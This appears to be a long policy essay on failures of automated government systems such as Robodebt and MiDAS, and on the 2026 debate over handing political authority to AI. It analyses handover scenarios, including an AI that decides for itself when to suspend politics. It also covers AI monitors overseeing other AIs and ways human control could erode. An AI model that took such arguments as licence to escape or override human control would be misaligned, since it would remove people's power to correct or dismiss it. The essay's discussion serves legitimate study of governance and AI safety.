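In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge who approved the latest compensation settlement called the Robodebt scheme "a fiasco in public administration" (Beach, 2026). The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

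Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, staff used to examine each file and could ask employers for information. They had checked about 20,000 files for each year of records. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, or about fourteen times as many per year. The old checks had probably found most of the real overpayments, so a mismatch in a remaining file was weaker evidence that the person owed money.

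The results of a pilot should have stopped the scheme, because they implied that 60% of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. But managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so a false debt counted as much as a real one. The scheme was part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention the averaging or the warning. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal.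 It found too little admissible evidence to prosecute the two officials, and cleared four other people of corruption.

Meanwhile, members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government kept using it. It stopped only after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law. Stopping the scheme took about five years from the first legal warning. Compensation is taking longer. A new government set up the royal commission in 2022, and the documents it made public led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million in 2021. Beach expects the last payments in July 2028. Some will go to people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

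### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the harshest rule came from how officials applied the law, rather than from the software. The government pays part of many parents' childcare costs, and parents pay the rest. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who made a mistake could lose the whole allowance. Someone who received €10,000 and paid €200 too little of their own share might have to return all €10,000. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, the parent had to repay within two years and could lose their car or home.

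The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, traces this rigidity to 2004. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had recommended a clause allowing exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, in effect because the benefits office had so many payments to make that it "should operate like a machine".

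From 2013, software helped decide whose applications officials would check. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of citizenship discriminatory. Staff checked the selected applications by hand, but this did not protect parents. An unbiased model would have spread the checks more fairly, but a parent with a small error could still have lost everything. The inquiry's remit excluded the risk profiles, and its report gives no count of the parents the model harmed.

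The benefits office also had a financial reason to be strict, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments. Civil servants in another ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who did not know the rules. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but the minister responsible at first thought their case was isolated. The highest administrative court accepted "all or nothing" until October 2019. The inquiry blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the benefits office. The affair brought down the government in 2021. Yet the data protection authority concluded in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

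The number of victims is still in dispute. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to seven sources close to the process who spoke to the newspaper NRC (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Many had qualified because the tax office had supposedly stopped their money without writing to them first. The office's records showed that it had written to many of them, but the responsible politicians blocked their use, reportedly because they feared being accused again of treating parents unfairly. The finance ministry responded that nobody could know the true number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the government used a second crude rule to make up for the first, again without properly examining individual cases.

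### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if the claimant did not reply, it could conclude that they had committed fraud. Many people never saw the questionnaire. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the US$47 million system also had a fault in how it imported data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. MiDAS ran for nearly two years without active human oversight.

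From October 2013 to August 2015, according to Open Minds (2017), MiDAS made false fraud accusations against 20,000 or more claimants. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

The error rates also vary because they describe different groups of cases. The widely reported figure of 93% comes from a state review of findings that the computer made alone. The state auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal, but people who appeal are more likely to be innocent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a larger group of about 28,000 cases, and the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. Even this figure, the lowest of the three and reported by the agency that made the mistakes, means that almost half of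 the accusations reviewed were wrong.

Poor notice made the errors harder to correct, because people who did not know they had been accused could not appeal in time. In autumn 2015 the agency promised that employees would double-check the computer's findings (FOX 17, 2016), but it was still reviewing old cases in 2017. The state fought a class action for seven years before settling it for US$20 million in 2022. By then the agency had also made the opposite mistake by removing fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, according to an audit reported by Bridge Michigan.

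### Would better software have helped?

All three systems were simple by current standards, and Robodebt's central calculation was a division. A modern AI system could have read the student's payslips, contacted her employer and seen that she had reported her income correctly. These failures are therefore poor evidence about the limits of advanced AI.

These cases are better evidence about the institutions that would choose an advanced AI than about the AI itself. Australian officials had a pilot, legal advice and tribunal rulings that all pointed to the same fault. A more capable system might also have detected the fault, but the officials already knew about it. If they had given an obedient system the target of saving A$1.7 billion, it might have become very good at finding people who would pay without arguing. A system with better values might have refused to send the demands, but managers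 who ignored their own lawyers probably would not have chosen or kept it.

Supporters of AI rule can fairly reply that people, not software, misled others and ignored the warnings. An AI official has no career to protect, and an honest one would have told the Ombudsman about the 2014 advice. But people also forced the corrections, from outside the departments. Judges, journalists, auditors and voters could obtain documents or remove ministers, and a ruler that nobody could overrule might not allow either. Australia's second settlement depended on thousands of documents that became public only after voters had changed the government.

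These records also can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because public inquiries investigate disasters, not systems that work well. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of all the automated systems that governments use and a comparison with how officials did the same work. Controlled experiments with judges make that kind of comparison, but for narrower tasks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended steps that would make better records possible, such as publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and giving a public body the power to audit them.

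### A forecaster that anyone can check

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a much more encouraging case. As of 6 September 2026, it had predicted the paths of storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its average error five days ahead was up to 30% smaller, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

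Choosing a good model is fairly easy here because forecasts can be checked against the weather within days. Every forecaster predicts the same storm, the forecasts are on record before it arrives, and a prediction does not change where the storm goes. The scores for 2026 came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, not from Google. There are many forecasts to score each season, and users can switch models if one gets worse.

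Repeated scoring also guards against picking a model that was merely lucky. DeepMind's model was the best of 11 in 2025, according to Semafor's *Google weather AI's 'gobsmacking' hurricane forecasts* (2025), but the winner among 11 will usually have had some luck. The 2026 storms were a fresh test, and DeepMind's model led again.

The scores can also show that a model is good at one task and bad at a related one. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storms' paths very well in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than assuming typical conditions. Its developers have since written a correction that cut this error to about a third in tests on past storms. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of strength in 2026, and a method that combines several models did better than both.

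The Center's forecasters can consult DeepMind's model before they issue their own forecast, so on storm paths, AI alone beat experts who had access to AI. This counts against the idea that people with AI advice will always do at least as well as AI alone. Part of the gap is deliberate. Models can shift back and forth every few hours, and the Center gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts because officials use them to plan evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average error but jumped around more than the official ones. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

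Even with storm forecasts, people have to decide how much accuracy to give up for steadier predictions, and whether to order an evacuation that may prove unnecessary. Most policy is harder to evaluate, and disagreement about its aims is only one reason. A housing subsidy may take ten years to show its effects, nobody can observe the same city without it, and landlords respond to the policy, whereas storms don't respond to forecasts.

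Some government decisions are tested quickly, however. Each appeal against a Robodebt tested the averaging rule, and each appeal in Michigan tested MiDAS. The results were terrible, but they did not automatically lead anyone to switch the systems off. In Australia the results were also hard to see, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing important tribunal rulings on social security. Governments could go further and suspend an automated system whenever appeals overturn more than a set share of its decisions. That would catch errors that people notice and have the means to challenge, but miss those affecting people who never appeal.

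### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach to Michigan's, starting with human review and loosening it gradually. In a pilot, AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions and sends them straight to the patient's pharmacy. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can prescribe by itself, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with allergy tablets is little evidence that the system can handle blood thinners.

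The threshold works well for common mistakes but is much weaker against rare ones. A system that made a harmful error in one renewal in 100 would have only about an 8% chance of getting through the first 250 without one. If it made a harmful error in one renewal in 1,000, that chance would be about 78%, and the 10% sample would then catch only about one such error in every 10,000 renewals. That much checking may be acceptable when the patient is already taking the drug, but it would be far too little for a government decision that affects a million people at once.

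Utah can also take these powers back easily. Its AI office sets up 12-month trials and needs the agreement of the relevant industry regulator (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). But officials can agree to a trial that experts oppose. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), is dated the following day. The dispute shows that a gradual process does not settle who decides when an AI system is ready for the next step.

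### Albania's AI minister

Diella started as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for public procurement and promised that public tenders would become "100% free of corruption". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens who are at least 18, so TechBriefly (2025) described the appointment as symbolic. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to the Tirana Times. Legally, then, a human politician holds the power and can be blamed for what Diella does.

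That is safer than giving the software authority of its own, but people also need to know what it does. DW reported after the appointment that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. The people who write its instructions or choose its data can be bribed even if the software can't, and outsiders can't check for their influence without those details. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj also told DW that existing laws did not define who was accountable for Diella's actions.

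The plans have since grown to include 83 assistants that would record parliamentary sessions, brief members on debates they had missed and suggest how to respond, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. In February, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government, claiming it had used her face and voice for Diella without her consent.

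Under Rama's procurement model of November 2026, people make the decisions, so Diella still has no record of governing by itself to compare with a human minister's.

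## Whether a better ruler would have the right to rule

Suppose an AI system has run a city's housing budget well for twenty years, auditors from every party agree on the results, and researchers who inspected the system found nothing wrong. The city would have solved the selection problem, but it would still have to decide whether to give the system the final say. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in "Against Against Handover" that people might do well to give an AI that much power, and several writers replied within weeks.

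### Government as a service

Alexander thinks of the state as a provider of services. People want safe streets, fair courts and help when they lose their jobs, and if machines would serve them better than officials do, people may as well automate the state. On this view, an AI that runs the state is like a water company and doesn't need a right to rule.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates two ideas that critics often treat as one. Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverism puts human interests first, but holds that giving aligned AI positions of control may be the best way to serve them. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, but he does not argue that AI deserves power more than people do.

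The comparison with services works well for much of what governments do, such as printing passports, which a machine can do without reducing anyone's self-government. But people who dislike their government still have to obey it and can't cancel it like a broadband contract. Somebody also has to decide which services to order. A city that hires a contractor to build 500 flats has already chosen flats over shelters, and the contractor's skill at building gave it no part in that choice. If the contractor could also decide what the city ordered, how much it paid and whether the contract ever ended, few people would still call it a contractor. So Alexander's argument supports AI officials much better than it supports a final AI ruler.

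Someone who agrees with Alexander could answer that citizens have so little influence now that hardly anyone would notice losing it. If a million people voted by tossing coins, one extra vote would decide the result about once in 1,250 elections. If the coins were weighted 51 to 49, it would almost never do so. But voters can still dismiss a government together, and a government that knows this has a reason to treat them decently. A permanent handover would end that joint power.

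### Five arrangements

Alexander describes five versions of handover. From weakest to strongest, they are Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

The term "Kemalist" refers to Turkey, where army officers saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. They usually left government to politicians, but they overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI in that position would leave ordinary politics to people and step in when it judged that they were breaking the most basic rules.

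"President Claude" suggests an AI in an office that a human now holds, with whatever courts and legislature surround it. "Parliament of Angels" suggests a group of benevolent AIs that decide together and might catch some mistakes that one AI would miss. In political philosophy, a "night-watchman state" is a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. An AI version would resemble Yudkowsky's Sysop.

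The last arrangement has no such limits. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests asking it to arrange things "as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks he favours this version but is not sure she has understood him correctly.

Whether anyone can overrule an AI matters more for the authority claim than how much the AI decides, and ranking the five by strength hides this difference. An AI president could make many decisions every day and still lose an election or be impeached. But if a night watchman controlled all the means of force, nobody could dismiss it or change its idea of theft, even if it decided very little. The Turkish officers who took power in 1980 said they were saving the republic, and the Kemalist AI would likewise judge for itself when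 to suspend politics, so even it could turn out to be the final ruler.

A city could make most of these arrangements removable. It could let the AI guardian delay laws for a year but not overthrow the council, or have voters decide every four years whether to keep the AI parliament. The exception is the AI god, which would become an official with unusual abilities if it needed the council's approval for another term.

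### Consent to a ruler for ever

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one. A person who builds AI at a large laboratory told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he thought nobody could now stop it from arriving. He feared that the alternative was everyone's death. If he is right, people may have good reason to accept AI rule. But their consent would be poor, like a signature given under threat, if they accepted because a few companies had left them no tolerable alternative.

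Teslo can't be demanding that everyone agree to be ruled, because no existing state has everyone's agreement. Most people were born under their government and would find it hard to leave. Bentham's Bulldog adds that citizens in a representative democracy already hand power to politicians. This is a good defense of an AI that voters appoint for four years, but a much weaker defense of a permanent ruler, because voters can take power back from politicians.

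Suppose 60% of a country votes to hand power to an AI permanently. The other 40% can never reopen the question. Eighty years later, nearly everyone under the AI's rule will have been too young to vote or not yet born at the time of the referendum. They might be very content, but their grandparents' vote does not count as their consent. John Stuart Mill argued for a similar reason that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale gives up the freedom that justifies respecting people's choices. A permanent handover is harder to justify than selling oneself, since it also gives away other people's freedom.

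Bentham's Bulldog has two further answers. One is that, on several plausible views, the desirability of a system of government depends on the quality of its decisions, whether or not people vote on them. He thinks the stakes are large enough for this to matter because the future may contain far more sentient beings than there are humans today, and a serious moral error could affect all of them. The argument is consistent, but anyone who accepts it should also accept a human dictator who governs slightly better than a democracy, which many people would take as a reason to reject the view.

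His other answer is that far more minds could be disenfranchised if history takes its ordinary course without a handoff. Digital minds may come to have interests of their own but no rights. Giving them votes would follow liberal principles, and they could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions without anyone having to abolish democracy.

If such minds had interests, excluding them would be unjust. But whoever owned the computers could create a million voters the night before an election, and copies of one system would probably all vote the same way. A country would need a rule about who may create new citizens before it could give these minds the vote. The argument also concerns only who should have a vote. It doesn't show that a mind with better judgement should have more votes than anyone else, which is closer to the authority claim.

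He also proposes a compromise in which humans keep control of nearby resources while AI directs the use of distant parts of space. This would meet much of Teslo's objection because people would still govern the places where they live, but for the same reason it gives little support to AI rule over people.

### Zhou's objection to a single will

Consent requires someone to give it, and Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that humanity has a single will to hand over. He thinks even one person is a coalition of wills struggling for control, and that no one has a coherent extrapolated volition for a machine to carry out. The struggle is often productive. No settlement could let every side win, so a permanent peace would leave some sides as losers forever. Zhou thinks those losers would be right to reject it, and he states that he does not consent himself.

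A removable AI ruler avoids much of this. Ana, who wanted shelters, may lose this year's housing vote to people who wanted subsidies, but she can look for allies and try again. Under a permanent ruler, she can only petition it. It might well listen and even change its mind, but she could do nothing if it didn't.

Under human governments, too, a small minority can lose every vote for a century, and an impartial AI might protect it better than the majority ever has. Zhou's argument is weak against an AI court that only enforces minority rights, provided that people can still amend the constitution and replace the court. He also concludes too quickly that no single force could be trusted by subjects who disagree, since people with incompatible wishes often accept the same referee.

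A referee works under rules that other people wrote, though, and the Night Watchman might not. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By his standard, people would be unfree under a Night Watchman that let them live as they liked but alone decided where its powers ended. Someone who thinks freedom means only the absence of interference would disagree, and would have much less reason to object to the Night Watchman.

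Part of Zhou's complaint is about AI doing things for people, regardless of who rules. He describes a friend who had Claude optimise a computer-controlled run through *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run. After a couple of days of prompts, the friend had a world record. Zhou felt he did not want this. He thinks the only future worth building is one that lets people improve themselves, rather than one that solves all their problems for them. Teslo likewise worries about how people would remain useful to one another.

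Even if citizens kept every right to dismiss an AI ruler, they could still have nothing important left to do. But that could also happen if everyone followed the advice of an AI adviser, so this objection is more about how much people should let AI do than about its right to rule. A city could let residents make some decisions that an AI would make better, such as how to design a park, because making them is part of what residents value.

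### When refusing would be wrong

Estlund calls the step from superior knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". But in his later book *Democratic Authority* (2008), he describes a case in which someone does seem to acquire authority without anyone's agreement. A flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help with the injured. Estlund argues that if it would be wrong for the passenger to refuse to accept her authority, his refusal does not release him from it. He calls this "normative consent".

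Supporters of AI rule could borrow the idea. If an AI government would save thousands of lives a year, perhaps refusing it would be wrong, and then the refusal would not count. This argument is more promising than one based on the AI's expertise alone, because it explains why a person might have a duty to obey.

But the flight attendant's authority lasts an hour or two and covers only the rescue. The passenger can see the injured people, and everyone on board agrees that they need help. An AI that coordinated the evacuation of a flooded city would be in a similar position, and residents who ignored its instructions might be doing wrong. If an AI set taxes for the next fifty years, it would be much harder to show that everyone who refused to obey it was making a moral mistake, because reasonable people disagree about what taxes are for. Estlund's requirement that a justification be acceptable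 across the range of reasonable views applies here too.

His objection has little force against an AI that voters appoint and can dismiss. A mechanic's skill doesn't make the mechanic anyone's boss, but the members of a racing team may choose the mechanic as their boss because of that skill. The mechanic's authority then comes from their choice, and the skill is only their reason for it. Voters could choose an AI as treasurer on the same basis.

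### Reasons that citizens can follow

In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), the philosopher John Danaher considered government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He argued that good results alone do not make decisions legitimate. People must also be able to take part in the decisions and understand how their government reached them. A system that works by finding patterns too complicated for anyone to follow threatens both.

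Elections do not fully meet this objection. Suppose an AI refuses a family a flat after weighing thousands of facts about every applicant. The family can vote against the AI in three years, but they need a reason now that they can check and challenge. The Australian student with a Robodebt at least had a chance of seeing what was wrong, because the calculation was a simple average. If a more complicated system had made the same mistake, she might have received a long, plausible explanation in which the error was hard to find.

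Few citizens can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, but most of them don't regard the bank as illegitimate. They rely on outside economists who can read its reasoning and say publicly when they think it is wrong. So Danaher's requirement seems too strict if every citizen has to understand every decision, but more reasonable if only some people independent of the ruler have to be able to. A superintelligence might fail even this version, because there may be no independent person who can follow its reasoning.

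Danaher doubted that measures such as having humans review the algorithms or improving human abilities would keep people involved enough. A limited AI might do better than he feared. A legislature could accept only rules that its members understood, like the simplified rule that players preferred in Koster's experiment. If the AI's own policy would house 600 families and the comprehensible version 580, a city that chose the comprehensible version would house 20 fewer families. Some cities would find that loss too great, and they could vote on which policy to adopt.

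### Whether human control would last

These objections leave room for a capable AI with limited powers, whose reasons people can examine and which they can remove. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also opposes handover, but doubts that such arrangements would survive the arrival of superintelligence. In his weekly survey the day before, he wrote that ruling out handover is not in itself a plan. As far as he can tell, every proposed alternative either involves something worse or would collapse, except not building superintelligent AI.

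Mowshowitz quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, on why this might be so. Roon writes that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that for decades the organisations that bet on machines did best. Roon adds that organisations end up giving more of themselves to the technology, whatever their original goals. This is the same competitive pressure that drives gradual disempowerment.

Small annual risks also add up, so an arrangement that looks safe this year might not last a lifetime. If human control had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. The 2% figure is invented, and people would presumably try to restore control after losing some of it.

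None of this would give an AI the right to rule. A democracy that will probably suffer a coup one day does not owe the generals power now. The argument is more relevant to what people should do. If they were certain to lose control anyway, an orderly transfer to a well-tested system might be better than a disorderly one to whichever system was in place. But they would have to be very sure they would lose control, because handing it over makes the loss certain. If human control is merely fragile, each extra decade of it has some value, and people can use the time to learn more about the AI.

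Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI to keep people in control. Aligned systems would monitor the others, stay ahead of any misaligned ones, and keep those too weak to endanger the world. They could do this faster than human inspectors. However, monitors that learned from much the same data as the systems they watch may share their blind spots. People would also need some way to replace the monitors. Without one, the monitors would amount to a government limited to security, even if people called them a safety tool. Mowshowitz thinks the post is excellent of its kind, but notes that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

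Parekh hopes instead for billions of AIs that work with and for eight billion people. If each person had a loyal assistant, no single system would rule, and the rest could outvote or ignore a faulty one.

This would spread power more widely than any of Alexander's five arrangements, but it would not do the work of government. When one resident's assistant tries to block a building and another's tries to get it approved, somebody still has to decide. Richer people could also afford more capable assistants, or thousands of them. Competition could still remove people from decisions, even if every assistant were perfectly loyal.

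Slower development would give people time to try arrangements like these while mistakes were still small. Limiting the pace requires a way to measure progress. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, over time and has suggested using it to track progress. Text prediction is only loosely related to the ability to run or overthrow a government, so a limit based on it might miss gains in that ability. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, wants companies to report to the government how much of their own AI development they have automated. These reports would be more direct evidence of whether people were still in charge of AI development. But slowing down only postpones the question of who should rule, and it works only if rivals slow down too.

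The clearest way to preserve self-government would be not to build superintelligence. That would also mean giving up any cures and inventions it might bring, and every company and state capable of building it would have to comply. An agency strong enough to enforce a permanent worldwide ban would itself need oversight, although people could staff it and vote on its powers. A ban also wouldn't end the problem entirely, because governments could still come to depend on weaker AI one department at a time.

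### A plan for handing over

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group's earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast, whereas *Plan A* describes what the group would like to happen. Teslo calls *Plan A* the most concrete account of handover. That makes it useful even to opponents, since Alexander's essay and most replies to it discuss the end state and say much less about how a country would get there.

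The plan depends on a political deal, and some readers objected that it assumes the United States government will make good decisions, or wondered which president could put the deal together. Another asked how the plan would change if AI progressed faster or slower than it assumes. These complaints apply to any safeguard for a transfer of power. A rule that officials must test an AI before promoting it works only if they are willing to accept that it failed, and Australian officials ignored a failed pilot of a far smaller scheme. A timetable can also undermine the rule if the AI reaches the next stage before its examiners are ready.

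A transfer of power would therefore need safeguards against the people in charge of it as well as against the AI. Courts or a legislature outside the project could have the power to stop the transfer, and each stage could expire unless they renewed it. As with any gradual transfer, these rules would protect people only until the last stage.

### What company leaders have said

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Some employees thought people should safely hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

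Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that neither efficiency nor security could ever justify giving up legitimacy or people's right to govern themselves. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), includes another part of the post, where he says that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI and that handing governance to AI is a bad idea. His stated position on the authority claim is therefore close to Estlund's.

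He distinguished governing from automating a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also suggested that people may need to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic had said earlier in November that it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model without real human supervision and understanding.

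The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that the post did not address Amodei's previous remarks on the subject, several of which Mills lists. In February, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values.

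The remark about safety fits his denial fairly well, since a country can let AI drive its cars and still make its own traffic laws. The idea about the economy fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, and it would be hard to call people self-governing if they could not change the AI's decisions about it. But he offered the idea as one possibility, and people could in principle vote on the values the AI used.

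Litigation also revealed an old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz, who dates the slide to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He found nothing closer to handoverism in the company's record, and judged that Amodei's denial was consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh notes that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Such statements are better evidence of opinion at Anthropic than of Amodei's own view, and expecting a handoff is different from wanting one. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at the company, has disavowed handoverism,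 so opinion there is also divided. Williams's point about other leaders still matters whatever Amodei privately believes, because a company's later decisions may depend on more people than its chief executive.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been as firm as Amodei. In an interview on 18 November, he said that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. He warned that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. Altman, Brockman and OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future". They gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mills also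 quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as rejecting a "handover" of society to AI.

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", arguing that they talk about human control while selling products that automate work, as his do. He is right that such slogans show little, and his own statements should be judged the same way. OpenAI's limit on relative capability is more specific than most such statements, and outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept to it if the company said what it would measure and who could order it to stop.

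All these leaders speak as if the public would remain in charge. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for building machines meant to replace people, and that voters would refuse if asked. If Amodei and Altman are right that they are building something that could become capable of running the country, the public has a claim to decide whether they should build it, as well as what powers it should have afterwards. Voters don't usually approve inventions in advance, but carmakers, for example, did not expect cars to become capable of governing.

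## What surveys say about consent to rule by AI

Lovely predicts that voters would refuse to let companies build machines meant to replace people. Since 2019, pollsters have asked about building such machines and about giving AI a part in government. Support for a governing role has ranged from about 15% in one German survey to 75% among Chinese respondents in another. Much of that range seems to come from the questions, which often leave unclear whether the AI would advise, decide within limits or rule.

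### Two European surveys

In January 2019, IE University in Spain asked 2,576 adults in eight European countries how they felt about letting an AI "make important decisions about the running of the country", and 25% were somewhat or totally in favour (*European Tech Insights 2019*). The AI described is at least an official, and could be a ruler, since the question doesn't specify whether anyone could overrule it.

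IE University's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), presented this as a preference for AI over politicians, although the question did not mention politicians. The release also called it a paradox that people favoured AI in government while 70% wanted politicians to curb automation. But the 25% who favoured AI and the 70% who wanted curbs could be entirely different people, since the two figures add up to less than 100%.

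Two years later, in January 2021, the university asked 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States how they would feel about having fewer members of their national parliament and giving the seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". According to IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), 51% of Europeans were in favour, though only 16% strongly. The sample of about 2,300 Europeans is too small for 51% to show that a majority was in favour. Support was above 60% among people aged 25 to 34, while most people over 55 were against.

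The report's summary describes this as support for "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", which goes further than the question did. If human members kept most of the seats, they could outvote the algorithm, and its role would be closer to an official's than a ruler's. Support was 75% in China and 40% in the United States. Chinese voters do not choose their national parliament in competitive elections, so they would have less to give up.

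Six countries were in both surveys:

| Country | In favour of AI making important decisions, 2019 | In favour of AI taking parliamentary seats, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

With roughly 300 people per country, each figure could easily be off by five or six points, but that can't explain a rise of 40 points in Spain. The use of different online panels and the start of the pandemic between the two surveys may account for some of the rise. The most likely reason for most of it is that the 2021 question also included a cut in the number of politicians.

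Diego Rubio, who directed the research centre behind the 2019 survey, thought its result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. That year's country figures don't fit this explanation well. The Dutch were the most favourable and the Portuguese the least, at 19%, yet the Dutch usually report more trust in their government than southern Europeans do. Mistrust explains the 2021 figures better, because Spain and Italy moved ahead once the question was about removing some politicians.

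The 2021 survey also asked whether people would rather have a human or an AI make certain decisions about them. About a third of Europeans chose AI to approve a work visa, 30% to approve their welfare payments and 25% to grant a mortgage. People who trusted an AI with the nation's laws would probably also trust it with their own benefit claim. Although the questions differed in form, many of the 51% may therefore have been expressing dissatisfaction with parliament more than support for the algorithm. When the survey asked what would most improve their belief in democracy, Europeans put ending corruption first, which Albania's prime minister promised when he appointed Diella.

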